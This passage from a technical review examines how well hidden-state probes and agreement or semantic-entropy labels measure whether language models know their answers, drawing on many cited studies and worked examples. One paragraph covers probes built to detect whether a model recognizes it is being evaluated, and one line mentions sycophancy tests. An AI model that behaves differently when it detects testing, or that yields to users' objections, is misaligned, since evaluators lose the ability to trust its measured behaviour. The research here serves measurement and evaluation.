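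*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* deliberately creates this situation by replacing the confidence in the model's fine-tuning examples with the probe's score. This is a sensible way to get better-calibrated statements, but afterwards a match between the probe and the model's stated confidence is no longer evidence for the probe.

In a less obvious case, *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical ratings of their own emotional state during conversations with probes for the same concepts. The probe explained 1.0% of the variation in the rating within a conversation before the rating question, 8.4% just after it, and 0.5% at the next measurement. The standardized association between probe and rating was between 0.09 and 0.33 after the rating's own question, but between 0.01 and 0.07 after questions about length or formality. Most of the match therefore appears only once the question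 that produces the label has changed the hidden state. An experimenter who reads the state at that point can predict the coming rating, but learns much less about the model's state before the question.

### Equal accuracy, different constructs

Even when the label is independent of the probe, a good prediction of it is ambiguous. The earlier split of an agreement label into $T$, $M$ and $e$ applies to any label:

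$$L = K + C + e$$

Here $K$ is the construct, $C$ a contaminant and $e$ noise, all independent, with variances 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A probe need not read only one of the first two, so let its score be a mixture, $S = aK + bC$. The total variance of $L$ is 1, so the correlations are

$$r(S, L) = \frac{\sqrt{0.4}\,(a+b)}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}, \qquad r(S, K) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes the second correlation and leaves the first as it was.

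| What the probe reads | Correlation with the label | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ and $C$ equally | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Mostly the construct ($2K + C$) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Mostly the contaminant ($K + 2C$) | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Only $K$ | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Only $C$ | 0.63 | 0.00 |

A perfect measure of the construct and a probe unrelated to it both correlate at 0.63 with the label. Testing on new questions does not distinguish them, because the new labels come from the same procedure and contain the same contaminant. Held-out accuracy rules out memorization of training examples, but not contamination of the labels.

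Researchers often choose a layer or a penalty by its held-out score, which can lead them to the wrong probe. Here they would choose the mixed probe, which scores 0.89, over the pure one, which scores 0.63.

### Why a check against correctness can also fail

Testing the probe against correctness exposes contaminants unrelated to correctness, but some contaminants also predict correctness, and this test can miss them.

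In a hypothetical test set of 100 yes-or-no questions and 100 open-ended ones, a model knows 40 answers in each group and guesses the rest, getting half of the yes-or-no guesses right and none of the open-ended ones. It therefore gets 70 yes-or-no questions and 40 open-ended questions right. A probe that detects only the format, giving all yes-or-no questions one score and all open-ended questions a lower one, has an AUROC of 0.65 for correctness (with ties counting as half). Its AUROC for whether the model knows the answer is 0.5. Training on agreement could easily produce such a probe, as the biomedical set of Kossen and colleagues suggests. Testing each format separately would expose it, because every question in the same format would have the same score.

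The correctness labels may be wrong too. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such errors do to AUROC. Let $p$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are independent of the score being tested, their formula simplifies to

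$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (p + q - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every method's margin above the chance level of 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion, so the methods keep the same ranking as long as $p + q$ exceeds 1.

The ranking can change when the errors depend on something that also affects the score. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures on four models and four question sets, and marked the answers in seven ways. Several of the measures varied with answer length, and so did the errors of some word-overlap marking schemes, which favoured short answers. Under those schemes, answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty measures. It came last when a language model marked the answers, and those marks were also closer to people's judgments on 450 answers. But a language model is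 a poor marker if it is also used in the measure being tested, for example to group the samples for semantic entropy, because the measure and the marks may then contain the same mistakes.

### Sampling noise

Some textbooks, such as *Evaluating Criterion*, count random measurement error as a form of contamination. The two are better kept separate because they need different remedies. More samples per question reduce random error but not contamination.

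In the earlier example, a model gives its most common answer to a question 70% of the time, so that answer's share of a batch of ten samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10} \approx 0.145$. If the cutoff for high agreement is 0.8, the question belongs in the low group, but 38% of batches will put it in the high group. With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.046 and only about 2% of batches give the wrong label. Questions far from the cutoff are rarely mislabelled. At a true rate of 0.95, ten samples give the wrong label about 1% of the time.

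The damage therefore depends on how many questions are borderline. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, all ten sampled answers were correct on 48.2% of 2,000 questions and none were correct on 36.5%, so only about 15% of questions had a mix of correct and wrong answers. These figures are based on counts of correct answers, though, and the wrong answers to a question may agree with each other or differ.

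Noise was a larger problem in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers stopped a model at many points in its solutions to hard mathematics problems and restarted it several times from each point to see how often it still reached the right answer. Their labels agreed with a more thorough reference at a rate of 0.64 with 8 restarts and 0.75 with 16.

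Their procedure also has the flaw that a label's expected value depends on batch size. In every batch, the model generates one restart by always taking its most probable token, and samples the others. Suppose the sampled restarts succeed 10% of the time and the unsampled one succeeds. The expected label is then 0.21 for a batch of 8 and 0.16 for a batch of 16. Subhnil and colleagues derive this dependence themselves, but they used the larger batches at only some of the points. The resulting difference between those points and the rest is systematic, so it does not average out over many questions as noise would.

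In the example with $K$, $C$ and $e$, ten times as many samples would cut the noise variance from 0.2 to 0.02. For the probe that reads $K$ and $C$ equally, the correlation with the label would rise from 0.89 to 0.99, but the correlation with the construct would stay at 0.71. A researcher could easily mistake the rise for a better measurement of the construct.

### Labels that come from an item's origin

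Researchers sometimes label an item by its origin without examining the item itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, study language models that judge other models' answers, and the labelled sets that researchers use to check those judges. They call a label provenance-inherited if it follows from the conditions that produced the item, such as the choice of model or prompt, rather than from a reading of the item that is blind to those conditions. Such a label can be correct and still be useless for validation, because the same conditions may also determine the item's length and style.

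To find out how much this matters, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to pick the preferred of two answers from surface features alone. The predictors were right 99.6% of the time on a set with inherited labels and 55% to 67% of the time on four public sets, compared with 50% for guessing. The 67% came from a set in which people had voted on the answers, so blind human labels can also follow surface features. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether their definition was incomplete or the voters liked longer answers.

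Probing experiments use inherited labels too. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (choosing the best explanation). They labeled each question with its benchmark's reasoning type. A linear probe on one layer of Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy, but it could have done so just by detecting which benchmark each question came from.

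A prompt can play the same role as a benchmark. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that do not. Two probes built from different wordings of that contrast were far less similar than two built from the same wording on separate halves of the items.

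Agreement labels come from behaviour, so they are not strictly inherited. But if an experimenter pools easy trivia with hard mathematics and applies one cutoff to both, the labels are almost inherited, because they nearly match the source of each question. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by using each question set's own median as the cutoff, which puts about half of the set's questions on each side.

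### Removing a contaminant by regression

A researcher who has measured a contaminant can try to remove its effect from the probe's score. The usual method, called partialling out, fits a regression that predicts the score from the contaminant, then tests the residual, the part the regression doesn't explain. Subhnil and colleagues did this for probes trained on correctness. When they partialled out reasoning length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number, the AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for an 8-billion-parameter one. These five variables account for a little over a quarter of the probes' lead over guessing.

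The rest may still be contaminated, because regression removes only what someone has measured. If a researcher can measure half of $C$ in the example above, removing that half from the equal mixture raises its correlation with the construct from 0.71 to 0.82, well short of 1. A measure that covers all of $C$ but is half noise does no better. In the mathematics experiment, a classifier given eleven features of the written reasoning and no hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. Some of those features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, are not among the five variables.

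Regression can also remove too much. If $K$ and $C$ correlate at 0.5, partialling $C$ out of a perfect measure of $K$ leaves a residual that correlates with $K$ at only $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.87$. If they correlate at 0.9, the residual correlates with $K$ at only 0.44. Subhnil and colleagues removed difficulty, among other variables, and a problem's difficulty for a model is closely tied to the model's chance of solving it. If that chance is the construct, 0.73 may understate how well the probe measures it.

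In the reasoning experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, benchmark and reasoning type were the same variable, so removing one from the hidden states also removed the other. When they regressed out the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%). They conclude that format explains the whole separation. But a linear probe would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly, so the regression cannot show whether the probe had been detecting format or reasoning type.

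More data from the same design would not help. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) makes this point about tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user objects. When a prompt changes two features together, "no reanalysis can pull them apart", and the remedy is to create the missing condition. For a probe, this could mean asking about one fact in two formats, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?"

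Chen and colleagues found some support for this remedy in the public sets. RM-Bench includes every pair of answers in three styles, and surface predictors did worst on it, at 55%. RewardBench was designed to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, but a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right for about 60% of its pairs, so the length bias had changed direction.

### Whether the number of options is a contaminant

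Neither regression nor redesign can settle what belongs to the construct. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (National Academies, 1991) describes the question "criteria for what?" as a useful guide in personnel work. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about edits to a text. Making a sentence more formal should change a judgment of its tone but not a judgment of whether it goes beyond the evidence.

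Whether the number of possible answers contaminates an entropy score depends on the construct the score is meant to measure. Entropy is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for a yes-or-no question and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats for a question with four options. This difference belongs in the score if the construct is the spread of answers. It also belongs if the construct is the chance of being right, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. If the construct is stored knowledge, the number of options is a contaminant, because adding two wrong options to a question does not change what the model has stored.

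Someone interested in knowledge can correct for guessing. If a model knows the answer with probability $k$ and otherwise guesses evenly among $m$ options, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/m$, which gives

$$k = \frac{ma - 1}{m - 1}$$

On the yes-or-no questions in the imagined test set, accuracy was 0.7, so $k$ is 0.4, the same as for the open-ended questions. The correction assumes that the model is equally likely to guess "yes" or "no" when it is unsure. It would fail if the model always said "yes" when unsure and most of the correct answers were "yes".

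Agreement would also be a misleading measure of that model's chance of being right. On a question it cannot answer, its agreement would be 1, although it might be right only half the time. The number of options is relevant to the chance of being right, but agreement gives it the wrong weight, which is distortion in Brogden and Taylor's sense.

Designers of systems that abstain should therefore keep the format in the score and correct its weight. In the imagined test set, the model is right on 70% of the yes-or-no questions and 40% of the open-ended ones. If the format were partialled out, the score would be 55% for both groups, and the system would abstain on too many yes-or-no questions and too few open-ended ones.

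## Repeated-sampling studies of what answer agreement measures

Before training a probe on agreement labels, researchers can check the labels by sampling many answers to questions that have a reference key. A model can repeat an answer for reasons other than knowledge: a short list of options, a low sampling temperature, post-training that sharpens its outputs, a preference for certain answer letters, or a misconception learned from the training data.

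### Temperature and post-training

When a model answers with a single token, the effect of temperature is easy to calculate. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose four options have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the most probable option rises from 0.5 to 0.69. Expected agreement rises too, but that option is no more likely to be right.

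*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found a similar effect in longer answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. At temperature 1, all ten sampled answers fell into one group on 40% of 790 questions. In a comparison of temperatures, the share was 62% at 0.3 and 38% at 1.5. These figures depend heavily on the grouping rule. Comparing word pairs gave the 40%, while comparing embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) gave 79%.

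Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can raise agreement much more. All ten answers matched on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. The size of the effect varies between models. The share was 5.5% for an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that variety of meaning fell after post-training, while variety of wording held steady or rose.

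The two papers partly disagree about which training stage is responsible for the loss of diversity. In the sequence of models that Liu followed, most of the loss came from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, one model line lost its diversity at that stage and another lost it earlier, during training on example answers. Reinforcement learning increased variety on most tasks in one of these two model lines, but *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes sampled outputs becoming steadily more alike as reinforcement learning proceeds.

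Answers should become somewhat less varied as a model learns the right ones. Agreement becomes misleading when it rises faster than accuracy.

### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

Ding measured how closely agreement follows correctness, using answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants sampled three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Together they collected 265,000 answers to 394 questions, with an average of 2.5 participants for each combination of question and condition.

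Ding then computed the Spearman rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation is 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. This report adds the last column below, calculated by subtraction from the paper's other figures.

| Model and prompt | Mean agreement, GPQA | Majority accuracy, GPQA | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME | Wrong at agreement of 0.8 or more, GPQA | Wrong below 0.8, GPQA |
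|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 50% | 70% |
| Mini (compared with nano) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 43% | 61% |
| Mini, plain prompt | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 39% | 61% |
| Mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 28% | 62% |
| Mini (compared with full model) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 36% | 68% |
| Full GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 48% | 65% |

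All twelve correlations are positive, and all remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. They look weaker than they are, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If a share $p$ of majority answers is right and few questions tie on agreement, the correlation $\rho$ converts to AUROC roughly as follows:

$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.5 + \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,p(1-p)}}$$

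The full model's correlation of 0.20 on GPQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest correlation, mini's 0.59 on AIME, corresponds to about 0.87. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Ding's data and reports AUROCs for agreement between 0.61 and 0.85.

The full GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA and the lowest correlation. Its agreement was at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its majority answers were slightly less accurate than mini's on the same questions. The weak correlation is partly a ceiling effect, since agreement scores that are mostly near the maximum vary too little to distinguish questions well. Telling mini to reason step by step raised its accuracy by about 7 points. The correlation also rose, but the increase could be due to chance.

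The data have clear weaknesses because the runners wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and the full model in May 2026 with recorded versions, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. The full model's answers again agreed with each other more (0.89 against 0.82), and the two models were equally accurate. The full model's correlation was again lower, but with so few questions, chance could easily explain the difference.

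GPT-4.1 has since been superseded, and the main audit included no models trained to reason before answering. Ding also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples each and no control over temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94 and a majority accuracy of 0.58. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 had a higher majority accuracy (0.63), and its agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus).

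### Agreement on a letter

A model's repeated answers to a multiple-choice question may agree because the model favours a position in the list. To test this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, and sampled 50 answers with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer, by content, across the orders on 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread, and still avoided it after shuffling put different content there.

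Mini's majority accuracy also fell from 0.50 to 0.29 after shuffling, which is harder to interpret. Avoiding D should not lower accuracy much, because the correct answers were already spread evenly over the letters. The confidence intervals overlap, so the fall may be partly chance.

Letter preferences also differ between models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference among answer letters. This pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it. Experimenters can guard against letter preferences by shuffling the options between samples and counting agreement on the content of the answers rather than their letters.

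### Errors that a model repeats

For 28% of GPQA questions, every runner who sampled the full GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement among the samples. On two questions whose correct answer was B, every runner got C, across several models and prompts. Ding acknowledges that a few questions may have a wrong answer key, but these errors are too regular to be due to sampling chance.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues asked whether a fixed preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain such agreement. Their method had four steps:

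1. Take a batch of samples whose majority answer is wrong.
2. Use other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate new batches by drawing answers independently with those probabilities, and keep the ones with a wrong majority.
4. Compare agreement in the simulated batches with agreement in the real ones.

The simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong batches on GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME. The shortfall may reflect the runners' different prompts, because a simulation in which the preference varied from batch to batch produced more agreement than was observed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also sampled five newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families under a single protocol. For these models, the fixed preference accounted for essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks. Drawing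 more samples from such a model would only measure its preference more precisely.

Small models show the same problem in a more extreme form. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two of them 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA questions. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Random guessing would get 25%, and Llama did better on its low-agreement questions. Majority voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, although it slightly raised average accuracy. Voting hurts when the model's most common answer is wrong but some of its samples are right.

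### Errors shared between models

If models from different companies give the same wrong answer, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training data or the question itself. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), while a baseline that preserved each model's letter preferences predicted 38%. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 (67%, baseline 31%). Opus matched it on 6 of 12 (50%), which was not significantly above the baseline.

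Larger comparisons support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

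Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much such overlap reduces the evidence that agreement provides. The errors of ten models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for equally correlated measurements, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, gives the same figure.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with Ding's. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But that figure includes questions that Llama answered correctly, whereas Ding's comparison covers only questions that both models got wrong. The questions were also open-ended, which allows many more wrong answers. A second model can therefore expose some repeated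 errors, but on questions that are hard for both models, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### The narrower claim for semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model repeats because of its training data, false statements it makes in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, and state that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

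Semantic entropy is easy to justify as a measure of arbitrariness because it comes close to measuring what the definition describes. Farquhar and colleagues also make the stronger claim that arbitrary answers come from a lack of knowledge.

Their main test used every wrong answer as a target, including the kinds they exclude. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. They call this a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. The reasoning is sound if repeated errors are harder to detect, because the overall AUROC is then a weighted average of a high figure and a low one:

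$$A = s\,A_{\text{repeated}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{scattered}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of errors that the model repeats. Tan and colleagues supply values for the other two terms. They counted an error as self-consistent when 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all matched the model's default answer in meaning. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on all other errors. The low figures follow largely from the definition, since errors whose samples all agree will have very low entropy. Probes trained on correctness did better, though they also detected repeated errors less well than scattered ones.

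For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, the AUROC was 0.46 for repeated errors and 0.88 for scattered ones. If a tenth of the errors were repeated, the overall AUROC would be 0.84, and if half were, it would be 0.67. So the score can become worse at predicting correctness even if it measures spread equally well. This may already be happening as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer scattered errors, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly.

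### Stronger models on financial exams

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both much stronger than GPT-4.1, on questions from financial exams and company reports. They mostly changed the input instead of resampling a fixed prompt. They applied up to ten kinds of change to each question, such as reordering the options or translating the text, with three variants of each kind, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

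They emphasize that 60% of all errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, but so did about 90% of all results. Their counts work out to error rates of 5.8% for high-consistency answers and 34% for the rest. Consistency was therefore a useful signal, and a better one than agreement was for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. But in 78% of the high-consistency errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so a stricter cutoff would remove few of these errors.

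They also present the small effect of the cutoff as evidence that the problem is structural, but the effect may be small partly because of how the score is calculated. The score is based on entropy over only four answers, the original and three variants. If they divided entropy by its maximum for four answers, one differing answer would lower the score from 1 to 0.59, with no possible values in between. Moving the cutoff from 0.6 to 1 would then change almost nothing for any model.

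Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the same questions, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. This is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than Ding's, because two models with no misconceptions in common would still tend to fail on the same hard questions.

### Agreement and difficulty

Agreement might also measure difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared several signals from one model with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. They used eight models and 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. The table gives each signal's average rank correlation with difficulty, first on all problems and then only on those the model answered correctly.

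| Signal | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, correct only | E2H-AMC, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across seven rewordings | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Length of solution | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |

Semantic entropy is thus a moderate indicator of how hard a problem is for other models. The length of a single solution predicts difficulty about as well and requires no repeated sampling.

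Bao and colleagues take the last two columns as evidence that these signals carry information about difficulty and do not merely predict whether the model answers correctly. But this comparison does not fully separate difficulty from the model's chance of being right. A model that would solve one problem 95% of the time and another 55% of the time may well get both right on a single attempt, and its answers to the second will vary more across samples. Comparing problems with equal success rates over many samples would be a stricter test.

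The measure of difficulty is also noisy. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. This noise lowers every correlation in the HARP columns. Difficulty for models also differs from difficulty for people, with correlations of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC.

### What an ideal probe of agreement would inherit

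A probe that predicted a model's expected agreement on every question without error would improve on the label only by removing sampling noise, which is already small with 50 samples. If it were trained on the full GPT-4.1's answers to GPQA, it would separate high from low agreement almost perfectly, but its AUROC for correctness would stay near the label's 0.62.

The probe's scores would also depend on the sampling conditions. For the same hidden states, training on labels collected at temperature 0.3 would produce higher scores than training on labels collected at 1.5. The majority answer can also change with the prompt, even when agreement is nearly unanimous. Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared pairs of answer batches that mini gave to the same question under different conditions in Ding's study. The majority answer differed in 40% of GPQA pairs, and in 17% when agreement was at least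 0.98.

Such a probe would be useful for tasks that depend only on spread. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree, and the rule used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. A probe could help set the number of samples in advance. When Ding instead used agreement to decide which questions to pass to a larger model, accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.36, compared with 0.40 for always using mini. The low-agreement questions went to the full GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate than mini.

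A given probe score also would not correspond to a fixed probability of being right. On GPQA, answers with agreement of 0.8 or more were wrong 48% of the time for the full GPT-4.1 and 28% of the time for mini with step-by-step reasoning. For the newer models on financial questions, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 5.8%. To convert the probe's output into a probability of being right, a user would need correctness labels for that model and type of question, and could instead use those labels to train a probe on correctness directly.

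## Experiments that train on behaviour and test on something else

Predicting agreement on new questions shows only that a probe can reproduce its label. A more demanding experiment trains the probe on a behavioural label and tests it on the property of interest, such as correctness, or on questions from an unfamiliar task.

Some success at predicting correctness is to be expected. Suppose a probe's score $S$ correlates with its label $L$, and $L$ correlates with whether the answer is wrong, $Y$. If $L$ is the only link between $S$ and $Y$, then

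$$r(S, Y) = r(S, L) \times r(L, Y)$$

If a probe correlates at 0.8 with entropy, and entropy correlates at 0.5 with errors on the same questions, the probe should correlate at about 0.4 with errors even if it detects only the spread of answers. A higher correlation could mean that the probe detects something more, but averaging out the sampling noise in the labels could also produce one.

Changing the task tests whether the feature the probe uses also correlates with the property on other tasks. A probe that detects topics on which the model performs well will fail when the topics change. But a probe can also pass by using a feature unrelated to the property, as long as that feature is common to all the tasks.

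### P(IK), a label that needs reference answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown, so the target was in effect the share of correct answers. A value head, an extra output added to the model, made the prediction at the last token of the question.

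Unlike agreement, this label requires reference answers. In the Australia example, the P(IK) target is 0.2 and agreement is 0.7. The target can also be higher than agreement. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that named numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, but its answers would hardly ever agree.

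The researchers fine-tuned the whole model along with the value head, so the value head is not a probe in the strict sense. Fine-tuning may have added information to the hidden states or made existing information easier to read.

The table shows AUROCs for a 52-billion-parameter model. One version trained on trivia alone, and the other trained on the first four tasks listed. Neither trained on the school mathematics problems.

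| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

So even with a label based on correctness, transfer was uneven. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version gave low scores to nearly everything, so its probabilities were far too low overall and also poorly ranked.

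Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) could measure how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's scores therefore contain some information specific to that model, but the differences are only about 0.06.

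They also trained each model to predict the other's record. B predicted A's record as well as A did (AUROC 0.863 for both). A predicted B's record less well than B did (0.846 compared with 0.872). Most of the ranking therefore seems to come from difficulty that the two models share.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues used a label that needs no reference answers. Their procedure has five steps:

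1. Let the model answer a question with its most probable tokens, and store its hidden states at the end of the question and at the end of the answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1.
3. Group the ten by meaning and compute their semantic entropy, which is high when the answers scatter.
4. Choose a cutoff and label each question as high or low in entropy.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from a stored hidden state.

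The cutoff is the value that minimizes

$$\sum_{j \in \text{low}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{high}} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy of question $j$ and the bars mark group averages. Take six questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3. A cutoff between 0.3 and 1.6 gives a sum of 0.31, whereas splitting the six evenly gives 1.57. The rule therefore puts the cutoff in the large gap. In their experiments, an even split worked almost as well.

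The experiments used four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and the biomedical set BioASQ. Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers of about 15 characters, while Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B gave full sentences. For short answers, probes at the end of the answer predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. Probes at the end of the question did only slightly worse, which means that much of the information about how the answers will vary is available before the model writes anything.

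The comparison on correctness matters more for validity. Kossen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on correctness labels, using the same number of examples, and tested how well both kinds detected wrong answers. When training and test questions came from the same set, the entropy probes' average AUROC was between 0.020 lower and 0.028 higher than the correctness probes'. On unfamiliar question sets, the entropy probes did better for every model, by an average of 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini, 0.077 for Llama-2-7B and 0.062 for Llama-3-70B. For Llama-2-70B, the average gain was 0.079 with short answers and 0.022 with full sentences.

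These averages cover only four question sets, and each probe was trained on a single set. This puts correctness probes at a disadvantage, because one set alone doesn't show which features are peculiar to it. But the entropy probes for Llama-2-7B also outperformed the correctness probes at various layers when trained on three sets and tested on the fourth, so neither the choice of layer nor the single training set is likely to explain the whole advantage.

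### Later comparisons

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) repeats the same-set comparison with four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 1,000 questions from each of three sets and takes the hidden state at the end of each question. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Question set | Sampled semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
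|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
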